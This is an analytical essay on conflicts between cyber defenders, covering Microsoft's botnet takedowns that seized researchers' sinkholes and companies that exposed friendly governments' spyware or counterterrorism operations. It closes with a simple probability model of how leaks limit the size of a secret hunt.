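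If the judge agrees, the order goes to the US registries, the organisations that keep the master records for endings such as .com. The registries redirect the listed domains to the company's own sinkhole. Registries abroad don't have to obey a US court, so the company has to ask them to help. If one of the domains already pointed to a researcher's sinkhole, the researcher's server stops receiving connections from the infected computers, and the owners of those computers stop getting warnings based on the server's data.

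Finally, the case becomes public. The defendants have a right to contest the seizure, so the company has to try to find and notify them. It publishes the court filings and subpoenas email providers for the account holders' details. Both steps can warn the suspects, and the filings can reveal evidence that other defenders were still using. Some of this risk is unavoidable, because the court allows secrecy at the start partly in exchange for disclosure later.

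### Zeus, March 2012

On 23 March 2012 Microsoft, the banks' sharing centre FS-ISAC and the payments association NACHA, accompanied by US marshals, seized two servers in Pennsylvania and Illinois, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Hampered Zeus Botnet Investigations, Researchers Say* (2012). Microsoft also took over many domains that criminals had used to run botnets built with Zeus, which steals banking passwords, and related malware. Microsoft said at the time that it aimed to disrupt these botnets and didn't expect to end Zeus.

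Microsoft's complaint listed 39 John Does, with nicknames, email addresses and chat accounts. Michael Sandee of the Dutch security company Fox-IT recognised some of the details. In Fox-IT's *Critical analysis of Microsoft Operation B71* (2012), he wrote that these matched, in content and order, information that Fox-IT and another company had sent to a private mailing list. Members could use each other's information only with permission. Andy Fried, who co-founded a secretive group of police and researchers called the ZeuS Working Group, also said that much of Microsoft's material was "cut-and-pasted verbatim".

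Richard Boscovich, the Microsoft lawyer who helped design the strategy, replied in an interview with KrebsOnSecurity (2012) that Microsoft had "absolutely not" known that any of the information was privileged, because its partners had presented it as their own work or as freely shared. Both accounts could be true, since a partner could have passed on the list's contents without saying where they came from. In that case, Microsoft didn't knowingly break a confidence, but it also didn't find out whose information it was publishing.

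Microsoft doesn't seem to have checked the details thoroughly. In May, KrebsOnSecurity (2012) reported that John Does 22 and 23 were already serving four-year prison sentences in Britain. John Doe 24's supposed nickname, "Veggi Roma", was a joke among investigators about the pizza order that had revealed where the gang lived. According to Fried, some of the email addresses belonged to researchers who had registered sinkholes.

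Those researchers found out when Google wrote to them. Microsoft had subpoenaed the records of more than three dozen Gmail accounts, and Google's policy was to tell the account holders, who had until 22 May to object. Any real criminal still reading one of those accounts got the same warning. Jon Praed, a lawyer who pursues online criminals, thought Google should have checked whether the holders deserved notice. Praed added in a comment below the article that some civil laws allow plaintiffs to gather evidence under seal. Microsoft might therefore have been able to avoid some of the publicity.

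Sandee's most serious charge was that Microsoft had hampered or compromised large police investigations in the United States, Europe and Asia, some of which Fox-IT had helped with. Sandee reported that the day after Microsoft's announcement, several suspects opened new accounts and reintroduced themselves to their partners. Investigators would then have to show that the old and new names belonged to the same person. CircleID's *Public private cooperation* (2012) mentions a further accusation that Microsoft had exposed aliases used by undercover investigators.

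The evidence for these harms varies. The leak is well documented because Microsoft published the names and Google sent the warnings. The evidence of the suspects' reaction comes from Sandee's account. The damage to police cases is only alleged, because Sandee named no investigation. Police officers who could confirm the damage would often have to keep quiet, so it may still have happened.

Boscovich said Microsoft couldn't have known about ongoing investigations and doubted that Fox-IT could either. His doubt about Fox-IT is weak, since police forces often ask security companies for help. He argued more convincingly that civil and criminal cases can run side by side and that Microsoft passes its evidence to the police. Boscovich, who had spent almost 18 years at the Justice Department, called the idea that a civil suit would destroy all these investigations "a fallacy".

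Much of the dispute was about whether to watch the adversary or act. Boscovich compared Microsoft to emergency doctors who stop the bleeding before a surgeon takes over, and warned that information goes out of date if nobody acts on it. Sandee cared more about what investigators could still learn. He also thought Microsoft had done very little to stop the harm, because one of the botnets was back within 24 hours and a criminal could build a new one with 100,000 computers for about $10,000. Boscovich replied that the strategy works through repetition, and credited earlier takedowns with a large fall in spam.

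Microsoft also seized sinkholes. Sandee complained that dozens of the seized domains were sinkholes or legitimate sites, and the Swiss researcher behind the blog abuse.ch later said the operation had taken several hundred of its sinkholed domains. Because the list of domains was public, others could check these claims. In the interview, Boscovich discussed only ordinary websites, several of which had gone offline for up to three hours. He said criminals had already compromised them without their owners' knowledge.

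Sandee and Fried both expected researchers to share less after this, particularly with Microsoft. Cooperation in general survived. In August 2015, for example, Sandee spoke at the Black Hat security conference with Elliott Peterson of the FBI and Tillmann Werner of the security company CrowdStrike. Their paper, *GameOver ZeuS* (2015), describes the gang behind a later version of the same malware. Their collaboration doesn't show how much anyone was still willing to share with Microsoft.

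### Citadel, June 2013

After the Zeus takedown, defenders could avoid seizing each other's sinkholes by checking a registry of sinkholed domains that the Swiss researcher had set up, according to Silicon UK. But when Microsoft and the FBI acted against Citadel in June 2013, Microsoft still seized more than 300 of the researcher's domains.

Computerworld reported that other sinkhole operators told the researcher they had each lost dozens or even hundreds of domains. The researcher estimated that researchers already held nearly 1,000 of the 4,000 domains Microsoft seized. If so, about a quarter of the seized domains posed no threat, and Microsoft gained little by taking them from other defenders.

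The operation may also have missed many domains that did pose a threat. G5 Cybersecurity's *Was Microsofts takedown of Citadel effective?* reports that the security company Sophos checked 72 Citadel domains and found that 51 per cent weren't on Microsoft's list. This was a small sample from the first week. By late July, Microsoft said it had disrupted almost 90 per cent of the world's Citadel botnets (Constantin, 2013, *Microsoft: Almost 90 percent of Citadel botnets in the world disrupted in June*).

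The best-documented harm is that some victims stopped getting warnings. The researcher said that Shadowserver, the non-profit that passed on the sinkholes' data, could no longer tell network owners about "several thousand" infected computers (iTnews' *Microsoft defends sinkholing Citadel*). Jisc (2013), which runs the UK's academic network, provided independent support for this on 11 June, when it told universities that its reports of Citadel and Zeus infections might fall in the coming weeks because researchers had lost their sinkholes. Without that notice, a university might have taken a lack of reports to mean that its computers were clean.

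The harm was probably small compared with the scale of the operation. In one week, computers at nearly 1.3 million addresses contacted Microsoft's sinkhole, according to Microsoft's *Initial revelations and results of the Citadel botnet operation* (2013). Even if "several thousand" meant 9,000, that would be less than 1 per cent as many. The infected computers on the seized domains were also contacting Microsoft now, so the information wasn't lost, but Microsoft wasn't yet passing all of it on. More than two weeks after the takedown, the company said it was still working to get essential data to Shadowserver and others as quickly as possible. If it did, victims the researchers had never seen would also have received warnings, and the takedown might have helped more people than it harmed.

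Boscovich told SC Magazine (reprinted by iTnews) that helping victims recover had been the first priority. He called the operation "very successful" but promised "to evolve the coordination of such efforts in future operations", which comes close to admitting a problem. Microsoft didn't explain in its published replies why it hadn't used the registry.

Microsoft worked with the FBI on the Citadel takedown. eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Shutter Citadel Botnets Seeking to End $500M Crime Spree* quotes a senior FBI official calling public-private relationships, in which both sides share intelligence, "the ultimate key to success". Microsoft's relationship with the FBI didn't keep the takedown from disrupting other defenders' sinkholes. To avoid that, Microsoft needed the same kind of relationship with the people running them.

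Critics also objected to how Microsoft treated the infected computers. Citadel blocked its victims from antivirus websites, and Microsoft used its control of the domains to send the computers new settings that removed the block. Microsoft had the court's approval to do this, but not the owners'. Claudio Guarnieri, a researcher and member of Shadowserver, told Silicon UK that if everyone took the same liberty, the result would be "complete and unmanageable chaos". One defender's change may do no harm, but several defenders could send conflicting settings to the same computer.

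### No-IP, June 2014

No-IP let people attach a fixed domain name to a device whose network address keeps changing, such as a home camera. Criminals used it to communicate with infected computers. Microsoft sued two alleged malware authors and No-IP's parent company, Vitalwerks, and a Nevada court gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Takes Down Bladabindi and Jenxcus Botnets*, Microsoft would send the known bad traffic to its sinkhole and, in principle, let the rest through.

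Many of No-IP's lawful customers also lost service, which Microsoft blamed on a technical error. Microsoft later settled with Vitalwerks, No-IP's operator, and accepted that Vitalwerks hadn't knowingly helped the criminals.

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Takes Action Against Alleged Malware Creators, Distributors* quotes Boscovich as saying that No-IP had done too little despite numerous reports of abuse. In response to an earlier warning by Cisco, No-IP said it could have fixed the problem if Cisco had contacted it. A company that hosts both criminals and ordinary customers can remove the criminals' accounts more precisely than an outsider can, but only if it knows about them and is willing to act.

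Securelist's *Microsoft seizes 22 NO-IP domains* reported that the seizure also affected hackers working for governments. A defender quietly watching one of these groups would have lost sight of it, or at least seen it move, because of a lawsuit about someone else.

### TrickBot, autumn 2020

TrickBot was a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware, and US officials feared that someone would use it to disrupt the November 2020 presidential election. On 22 September and 1 October, somebody sent the infected computers a new configuration that cut them off from the criminals by making each computer look for its controller at its own address. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that somebody had also added millions of fake victims to the criminals' database.

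Officials told the Washington Post that this was the work of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Winterford reports in *Cyber Command and Microsoft pile in on TrickBot* that the operation surprised the private analysts who were planning their own takedown. On 6 October Microsoft and FS-ISAC went to court, arguing that TrickBot infringed Microsoft's copyright by disguising itself as part of Windows. They won an order to disable its servers in the United States. Sanger and Perlroth (2020) reported in *Microsoft takes down a risk to the election* that the two operations were apparently not coordinated.

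The overlap could have hurt Microsoft, since Cyber Command's operation warned the criminals two weeks before the court order. If they had moved their servers in that time, Microsoft's evidence would have been out of date. The overlap could also have helped if the second operation hit the criminals while they were still repairing the damage from the first. The CyberWire reported that they recovered relatively quickly from both of Cyber Command's attacks, but with a good deal of frustration.

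None of this shows that either operation damaged the other, though the short interval between them makes their effects hard to separate. They may have avoided interfering with each other only by luck, because Cyber Command changed the infected computers' settings while Microsoft shut down servers. If Microsoft had instead used a sinkhole to count victims, as it did with Citadel, the count would have missed any computer still contacting itself because of the changed settings.

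### Why defenders collide

US civil procedure does little to make a company check for other defenders. The judge decides whether the plaintiff has shown serious harm, and relies on the plaintiff's description of the facts. In the Zeus case, Microsoft told the court that its sinkhole would break off each connection before receiving any content. Sandee tested the sinkhole and found that it accepted whole messages, which could include victims' passwords. If that is right, the court, hearing only Microsoft's side, missed an error about Microsoft's own equipment, so it was unlikely to catch an error about a Swiss researcher's equipment.

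Secrecy makes it harder for defenders to check with each other voluntarily before a takedown. Boscovich told Krebs that he limited who knew because somebody might reveal the plan by mistake. He also said that a judge who saw statements from 30 or 40 people might ask whether the criminals already knew, which would make a secret hearing hard to justify. He complained that nobody from Fox-IT had called to discuss its concerns, but Fox-IT couldn't have called before the takedown because it didn't know one was planned.

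The worry about leaks is reasonable, but a company can check its takedown list without telling 40 people. If one trusted person compares the list with everyone's sinkholes, only one more person has to know the plan. This is the main argument for registries.

Companies also gain from going first. Sandee and the Swiss researcher both dismissed Microsoft's operations as publicity. Boscovich admitted that Microsoft benefits but insisted that it also wanted to protect people. Even a company without cynical motives has reason to act early, because if it waits for another defender to finish, it may lose the credit and its customers will keep losing money. If it goes ahead and ruins somebody else's investigation, others bear most of the harm.

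A researcher's sinkhole can be hard to tell from a criminal's server, partly because researchers disguise their sinkholes. This may explain some of the Zeus seizures, although Sandee thought the sinkholes on Microsoft's list were easy to recognise. It's a weaker excuse for the Citadel seizures, because a registry was available to check against.

### Have takedowns become safer for other defenders?

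Microsoft's action against the Necurs botnet in March 2020 suggests it had learned from the complaints. The court order covered the botnet's existing domains under US control but exempted any "determined to belong to legitimate security researchers", according to Shadowserver. Shadowserver, which had lost data in the Citadel takedown, now had staff at Microsoft's headquarters to help. It distributed the sinkhole data free to national response teams covering 136 countries and to more than 4,600 network owners.

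The Necurs operation also prevented future collisions. Researchers had worked out the formula that generated the botnet's domains and calculated 6.1 million domains it might use over the next 25 months. The order allowed only Microsoft, Shadowserver and a foundation Shadowserver had created to register the unused domains under US control. This kept independent researchers from setting up sinkholes there that Microsoft might later seize by mistake. But it also meant they had to rely on Microsoft and its partners for data they could once have collected themselves.

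Companies and governments have since divided up targets. In October 2024 the US Justice Department seized 41 domains from a Russian hacking group by warrant, and Microsoft seized another 66 through a civil suit (SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department and Microsoft target Russian phishing campaigns with domain seizures* (2024)). In 2025 Microsoft worked with the Justice Department, Europol, a Japanese cybercrime centre, Cloudflare and the security company ESET against Lumma, malware that steals passwords.

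Joint operations continued in 2026. Microsoft and Europol acted against Tycoon 2FA, a service that helped criminals get past two-step logins. In June the FBI, Google and the network operator Lumen acted against a phishing service (ThaiCERT 2026, *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform*). In September Microsoft and Google, its competitor in many markets, shut down a criminal marketplace together (Cawley 2026, *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines*). A month later, Microsoft worked with Japan's police and the hospitals' information-sharing centre against three phishing platforms (Greig 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*).

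Some civil takedowns have also led to arrests, which is evidence that they don't generally ruin criminal cases. Microsoft seized 338 domains from the phishing service RaccoonO365 in September 2025, and Nigerian police made arrests linked to the service that December. An Egyptian court sentenced members of another group in February 2026, just over a year after Microsoft seized 240 of its domains. These examples come from Microsoft, though, and wouldn't include suspects who fled after a takedown.

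These operations show that the participants coordinated with each other, but provide little evidence of the effect on defenders who were left out. A press release would have made the Citadel takedown look just as cooperative, since the FBI, banks and several technology companies took part. People who announce a takedown have little reason to mention a researcher who lost a sinkhole. The exemption in the Necurs order is better evidence of improvement, because it protected defenders who weren't part of the operation.

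Microsoft's relations with independent researchers are still tense. In May 2026, some of them objected to a Microsoft blog post that seemed to threaten to use its Digital Crimes Unit, the team behind its takedowns, against people who publish unfixed software flaws (Windows Central's *They will ruin my life*). That dispute wasn't about a takedown, but a researcher who fears a lawsuit from Microsoft is probably less likely to tell the company which servers are sinkholes.

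Takedowns are also becoming faster. Microsoft's investigators used its AI assistant, Copilot, to find links between two malware operations, Amadey and StealC, in minutes instead of hours or days. The company's Statutory Automated Disruption programme now continues to disrupt Lumma to stop it from re-forming. Police and their partners acted against StealC in June 2026 and again in November, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*, so repeated action is necessary. Automation leaves less time to call other defenders, but software could check every domain against a registry before seizing it, if researchers keep the registry up to date.

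More companies may soon act against criminals. Google has set up its own disruption unit, and in August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme under which approved US companies can carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups with government permission (Paul, Weiss' *White House establishes program to allow private sector to engage in certain cyber operations*). The number of pairs of companies whose operations could conflict rises from one with two companies to 45 with ten.

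In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the government needs a way to deconflict these operations before they start. Otherwise, companies could disrupt American or allied intelligence and military operations against the same targets. The check would have to work without revealing classified operations to the companies. The programme also bars the companies from attacking groups tied to foreign states, but working out whether a criminal gang has such ties can take months, and by then the gang may have moved to new servers.

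## Defenders who exposed a friendly government's operation

In the botnet takedowns, defenders damaged each other's work while attacking a common enemy. Defenders also sometimes shut down an operation that looks hostile but belongs to an ally. For example, a security company might find spyware on its customers' phones, block it and publicize it. The operator may turn out to be a police force or intelligence agency watching suspected terrorists.

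### Why a police operation looks like an attack

Police who want to read a suspect's encrypted messages often have to break into the phone, because the messaging company can't read the messages either. Much as a criminal would, they exploit a flaw in the software, install hidden spyware, and send the data to a server that nobody can trace to them. Many buy the spyware from a company that also sells it to other governments, so the same code may be on a terrorist's phone in one country and a journalist's in another. Finding it therefore doesn't show a defender who is using it or why. Google's threat intelligence team reported in *The Proliferation of DarkSword* that several commercial spyware sellers and suspected state hackers had used one set of iPhone exploits, in separate campaigns, since at least November 2025.

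Undercover police work can look like abuse even when it involves no hacking. CERT-EU (2019) described how US immigration officials created social media profiles for a non-existent university and its staff. The profiles broke Facebook's rules, and the operation led to 161 arrests.

The police can't label their spyware, because a suspect could look for the label too, and criminals would copy it. Telling the company privately is also risky, because a large company has staff in many countries and one of them might talk. The police would also be revealing a flaw in the company's product, which the company will want to fix. A researcher can tell other defenders about a sinkhole without revealing a flaw in their products.

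Experts can sometimes guess who is behind an operation. A former senior US intelligence official said in MIT Technology Review's *Google's top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (2021) that Western operations have hallmarks visible in the code. But code can at best suggest who wrote a tool, and it can't show whether a judge approved the tool's use on a particular phone.

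### WhatsApp's warning, October 2019

In May 2019 WhatsApp, owned by Facebook (now Meta), disclosed that attackers had used a flaw in its app to install spyware. The company informed European privacy regulators, gave information to US law enforcement for an investigation and briefed human rights groups, according to Drozdiak (2019). The spyware came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells to governments. On 29 October WhatsApp sued NSO and warned roughly 1,400 users that an "advanced cyber actor" might have reached their phones.

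One of them was a suspected terrorist in Western Europe. Slashdot's *Police Tracked a Terror Suspect on WhatsApp* quotes at length from the Wall Street Journal's report, which relies on the unnamed official in charge of the case. Investigators had a tip that the suspect belonged to a group planning an attack around Christmas. A judge had authorised them to get into the phone by any available means, and they used their government's contract with NSO. Facebook didn't know that this country was an NSO customer. After the warning arrived, the phone went dark. "We only had that one phone," the official said. Officers lost access to the messages but still had the suspect under traditional surveillance.

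The harm to other investigations is less certain. The same official had heard from counterparts elsewhere in Western Europe that more than ten "may have been" compromised. The Times of Israel's *Facebook reportedly derailed Europe terror probe by alerting users of phone hack* cites another unnamed official, who told Israel's Channel 12 that the warning had foiled about 20 cases, including some against suspected terrorists and paedophiles. Neither official identified a country or described an attack that the police then failed to prevent, and both had reason to defend the use of spyware.

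The dates are also hard to reconcile. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WhatsApp CEO says officials who are US allies are among targets*, WhatsApp's chief executive, Will Cathcart, says the company recorded the attacks on the 1,400 users over two weeks. Those weeks presumably came before the disclosure in May, yet the police had reportedly had access to the suspect's phone for only a few days. Perhaps they tried the phone in the spring and got in by another route in the autumn. If so, the warning was about the spring attempt, but it scared the suspect away while the police had access by the later route.

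The investigators could have anticipated this. WhatsApp's disclosure in May gave NSO's customers five months' notice that the tool had been detected. Facebook had also promised in 2015 to warn users whenever it suspected a government was attacking their accounts (Fortune, 2015).

WhatsApp also had good reason to warn people. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, worked with the company and found that more than 100 of the 1,400 were journalists, dissidents, religious leaders or similar targets. CPJ's *After WhatsApp spyware allegations, Indian journalists demand government transparency* (2020) reports that one Indian recipient of the warning, Saroj Giri, was preparing a lecture on the panopticon, a prison design in which one guard can watch everybody. WhatsApp could not tell which of the remaining 1,300 or so were under court-approved surveillance and which were people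 a government simply disliked.

### Google's patches, 2020 and 2021

Early in 2020 two Google teams found websites rigged to attack visitors' devices. Google Project Zero's *Introducing the In-the-Wild Series* (2021) describes the operator as "highly sophisticated" and lists four zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about. In October the operator returned with seven more. Stone (2021), a member of Project Zero, reports that when Google patched one of the flaws in its Chrome browser, the operator switched to another. Google reported the flaws in other companies' products to those companies, which fixed them.

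Google published its findings in January and March 2021 without naming the hackers or their targets. MIT Technology Review then reported that the hackers worked for a Western government and were conducting a counterterrorism operation. Google's teams had known who the hackers and targets were. The company left out the domains and the details of the malware, both of which would have helped others identify the operation. It isn't clear whether Google warned the government first.

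The technical evidence is excellent because Google published it. The claim about counterterrorism depends on one publication's unnamed sources, and Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* notes that neither the country nor the targets seem to have been publicly identified. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how much the operation mattered.

The patches probably did more harm to the operation than the articles. By the time Google published, the servers it had studied had been offline for months. A company can leave names out of its report and delay publishing it, but it still has to release the patch to protect its users.

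### Slingshot, March 2018

On 9 March 2018 the Russian security company Kaspersky published a report on spyware it called Slingshot, which had spread through hacked routers in Africa and the Middle East for at least six years. Current and former US intelligence officials then told CyberScoop that Slingshot belonged to the US military's Joint Special Operations Command. Slingshot reportedly collected information on members of ISIS and al-Qaeda, often by infecting computers in internet cafés they used.

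CyberScoop's *Kaspersky's 'Slingshot' report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation* quotes a former official who thought the military had probably already abandoned some of the servers, because the standard procedure is to "kill it all with fire once you get caught". Other officials feared for soldiers' lives. These sources were anonymous and described harm they expected, and Kaspersky was suing the US government over a ban on its products at the time. The technical clues do support an American origin. One module shared its name, Gollum, with a tool in a leaked memo from the National Security Agency (NSA), and Slingshot used an installation technique otherwise known only from two groups that researchers have linked to the NSA and the CIA.

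Accounts differ on whether Kaspersky knew whose operation it had exposed. A senior US official found it hard to believe that such skilled researchers didn't know. A source close to the company said that some of them may have suspected one of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but couldn't have been sure. Kaspersky might have exposed the operation even if it had been certain. In *We aggressively protect our users and we're proud of it* (Kaspersky, 2017), the company's founder had already described people in his line of work as siding with users and causing headaches for spy agencies.

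### The extremist forum, 2008

Governments also do this to each other, and even to themselves. The Washington Post's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010) describes an online forum for extremists that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to uncover terrorist plots. According to NBC News' version, *For cyberwarriors, murky terrain*, the forum had helped the Saudis arrest some extremists before they could attack. But dozens of Saudi fighters were entering Iraq each month, and American commanders came to believe some were using the forum to plan attacks on US troops.

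A task force that included the CIA, the military and the Justice Department debated whether to close the forum. The CIA said this would lose valuable intelligence, while the NSA argued that it was a legitimate way to protect soldiers. The military won and dismantled the forum in 2008, accidentally disrupting more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. A US counterterrorism official said the intelligence was lost, relations with allied services suffered and the extremists moved to other sites. Some Saudi officials had known of the plan, but several princes were furious.

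The account relies on four former senior officials who spoke anonymously, but they describe both sides' arguments in detail. Specialists on extremist forums found it plausible enough to work out which forum was involved. Jihadica's *Spy Forums* settled on al-Hesbah and called the lack of coordination between agencies "appalling". That criticism seems misplaced. The agencies wanted opposite things even though they had coordinated, in the sense that each knew what the other was doing and why.

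A veto in one country doesn't always bind its allies. According to the Investigative Project on Terrorism's *Hacking Terrorist Websites Commonplace*, the CIA blocked a US military plan to attack an al-Qaeda magazine, but British intelligence was already hacking it.

### Should defenders consult friendly governments first?

The first argument for consulting them is that exposing a counterterrorism operation could lead to deaths, whereas most security incidents lead to a loss of money or privacy. The former official who spoke to MIT Technology Review added that some US allies can't quickly rebuild a lost operation, and that a democracy's spies, who answer to elected governments, deserve different treatment from an autocracy's. Some security companies already remove a friendly government's malware from their customers' computers without publicising it. Some Google employees thought counterterrorism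 operations should be off limits for publication, and in 2022 the Pwnie Awards, in which security researchers honour and mock each other, gave Google the prize for "Lamest Vendor Response".

Google answered that somebody else will eventually use the same flaw, and there is now good evidence for this. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools*, reported that a toolkit called Coruna, probably built by the contractor L3Harris for Western spies, had reached Russian government hackers and Chinese criminals. Schneier, in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, cites two former L3Harris employees who said the company's hacking division had developed at least part of Coruna.

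The risk of leaving flaws unpatched grows with the length of the delay. Suppose each unpatched flaw has a 2 per cent chance per month of reaching another attacker, a figure invented for illustration. If a government keeps 11 flaws open for nine months, the chance that at least one gets out is about 86 per cent. If it keeps them open for one month, the chance is about 20 per cent. Pixel Envy calls the risk of leaving a flaw unreported "fixed and known", which isn't quite right, since a delay of a few days is much less risky than a delay of a year.

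A friendly government may also be spying on people the company would want to protect. The best-documented example is from Italy. Early in 2025, WhatsApp warned users that they had been targets of Graphite, spyware from another Israeli company, Paragon. Two of the targets, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, had founded a charity that rescues migrants at sea. The Italian parliament's intelligence committee, COPASIR, questioned the spy agencies, Meta and Paragon. That June it acknowledged that the government had used Graphite on both men, according to Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*. International IDEA (2025) reports that the committee considered this lawful because the agencies were investigating suspected help for illegal immigration, not the men's human rights work.

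Italy's contract with Paragon barred the use of Graphite on journalists and human rights activists. After the public outcry, the government suspended the contract in February 2025 and ended it in April, according to L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025). WhatsApp's warning thus led to the agencies losing the tool. The committee denied that Italian intelligence had targeted a third person, the journalist Francesco Cancellato. Prosecutors have since confirmed that someone hacked him with Graphite, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026).

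If WhatsApp had asked the Italian government beforehand whether the surveillance of Casarini and Caccia was legal, it would presumably have said yes. A government can confirm that an operation is official, but that doesn't show that the company ought to help hide it. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and later led the Cyber Threat Alliance, told MIT Technology Review that many Western democracies oversee their security agencies much less than the United States does.

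A global company also has to decide which governments count as friendly. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, amarao (2021), mocked the idea of giving agencies advance notice by imagining Google discussing a delayed patch with Russian intelligence. If every security company deferred to its own government, Kaspersky would have to keep quiet about Russian operations, and American officials would not want that.

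### What better communication could settle

Several of these disputes involved a lack of information, but in others the two sides understood each other and disagreed.

| Case | Did whoever acted know whose operation it was? | Could advance notice have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2019 | Not in the European terrorism case | Yes, the police could have prepared |
| Google, 2020–21 | Reportedly yes | Partly, by giving the operators time to adjust |
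| Slingshot, 2018 | Disputed | Hardly, since the US military would not confide in Kaspersky |
| Forum, 2008 | Yes | No, the agencies had already argued it out |
| Italy, 2025 | Unclear | No, the government would have defended the operation |

Police can benefit from advance notice without revealing anything. WhatsApp could have told governments a week ahead that it would warn everyone NSO's customers had attacked. The European team could then have arranged another way to follow its suspect without disclosing the investigation. But governments spying on journalists would also have a week to wipe the evidence from the journalists' phones. WhatsApp could tell only the governments it trusts, but it would again be choosing which governments to favour.

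Companies and governments can also negotiate over publication more easily than over patches. Waiting a month to publish an article about a fixed flaw endangers few people, while leaving a flaw open endangers everyone who uses the software. An agency that depends on the flaw and the company that sells the software therefore have conflicting goals, even if they trust each other completely. The 2008 forum involved a similar conflict, over intelligence gain and loss.

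### Defenders that act automatically

In spring 2026 WhatsApp found that about 200 people, mostly in Italy, had installed a fake version of its app. It logged them out and warned them, according to The Record's *WhatsApp warns users of fake app used for spyware*. The Next Web's *WhatsApp just caught an Italian spyware firm* (2026) reported that the fake app's maker, a subsidiary of the Italian company SIO, develops spyware for police and intelligence agencies. Some of the 200 may well have been criminal suspects. WhatsApp's security team handled this case, but an AI system could follow the same rule and, within seconds of detecting spyware, cut it off and tell the victim.

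An automated defender that judges only by technical evidence will treat every covert operation as an attack, because the code doesn't show whether a court authorized it. This is probably the right default for blocking and patching. It protects users at once, and the alternative is to give every AI-assisted defender a list of approved government spyware, which criminals would want to steal. Warnings and publications are different because nobody can take them back. WhatsApp had five months between its disclosure and its warning, in which a government could at least have made contact, but an automated system could eliminate that delay.

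Adding a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer has someone to ask and is willing to wait. People reviewed Google's findings, reportedly knew whose operation it was, and went ahead. A reviewer at WhatsApp who had never heard of the European investigation would also have approved the warning. An automated defender could reasonably block malware without approval but hold any public report until a person has checked with other defenders. That check would need a short deadline so that an agency couldn't delay the report forever.

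AI can also end a covert operation without detecting it, by finding and fixing a flaw in the course of routine work. Any agency that was using the flaw loses its access, and the company never learns that there was an operation to discuss. In a hunt for one dangerous actor, defenders who had posed as the adversary's associates, or taken over one of its servers to watch the rest, would also be at risk because they would look like part of the adversary to every automated defender.

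## How information reaches the hunted

The risk of a leak limits how many defenders a hunt can usefully include. Suppose *n* people know a secret, and each has the same chance *p* of leaking it, whatever the others do. The secret survives only if nobody leaks it, which has a probability of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret is 90 per cent with ten people, 61 per cent with 50 and 37 per cent with 100.

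With only secrecy to consider, the best group would have one member. But one defender will probably not find the adversary. Suppose each member also has an independent chance *q* of finding the adversary, and any leak ruins the hunt. The chance of finding the adversary with the secret intact is then

(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table shows the best group size when each member has a one in ten chance of finding the adversary.

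| Each member's chance of leaking | Best group size | Chance of success at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44 | 95% |
| 1% | 23 | 72% |
| 5% | 11 | 39% |
| 10% | 7 | 25% |

In the 1 per cent row, a 24th member would raise the chance of finding the adversary from 91.1 to 92.0 per cent, a relative gain of just under 1 per cent, but would reduce the chance of keeping the secret by 1 per cent. A group of 100 would almost certainly find the adversary but would succeed only 37 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a group of five.

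A group can partly escape this limit by telling most of its members very little. If 50 searchers know only which indicators to look for, and five people know whose indicators they are and what will happen next, the secret depends on only those five. The chance of success then rises to about 95 per cent, as long as the list of indicators does no harm if it leaks.

The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, but some have a common cause, such as a law that makes every company in one country report to its government. Suppose 100 recipients fall into ten groups of ten, and each group has a 1 per cent chance of leaking as a unit. Each recipient is as likely to leak as before, but the information now stays secret 90 per cent of the time instead of 37, because there are only ten independent chances of a leak. Adding a company from a country already represented does not raise the risk of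 a leak, while adding the first company from a new country introduces a separate 1 per cent chance.

Members also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 95 of the 100 have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking and the other five have an 18 per cent chance, the average is still about 1 per cent, and the secret is kept 34 per cent of the time. Without those five, it is kept 91 per cent of the time. The hard part is working out who they are.

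### Recipients who pass a warning on

Microsoft launched the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008. Through it, Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws in its products before the patches come out, usually two weeks ahead, according to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. The companies can then protect their customers from the day the patches are released. They sign non-disclosure agreements because the same details would help an attacker.

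In March 2012, code for attacking a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognised data in it that he had written for his own report. Microsoft traced the leak to a MAPP member, Hangzhou DPTech, and expelled it. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* treats the expulsion as a sign of how much the programme relies on confidentiality. Microsoft had good evidence to act on because the leaked code contained traces of its origin. A defender can create such evidence deliberately by giving each recipient a slightly different copy.

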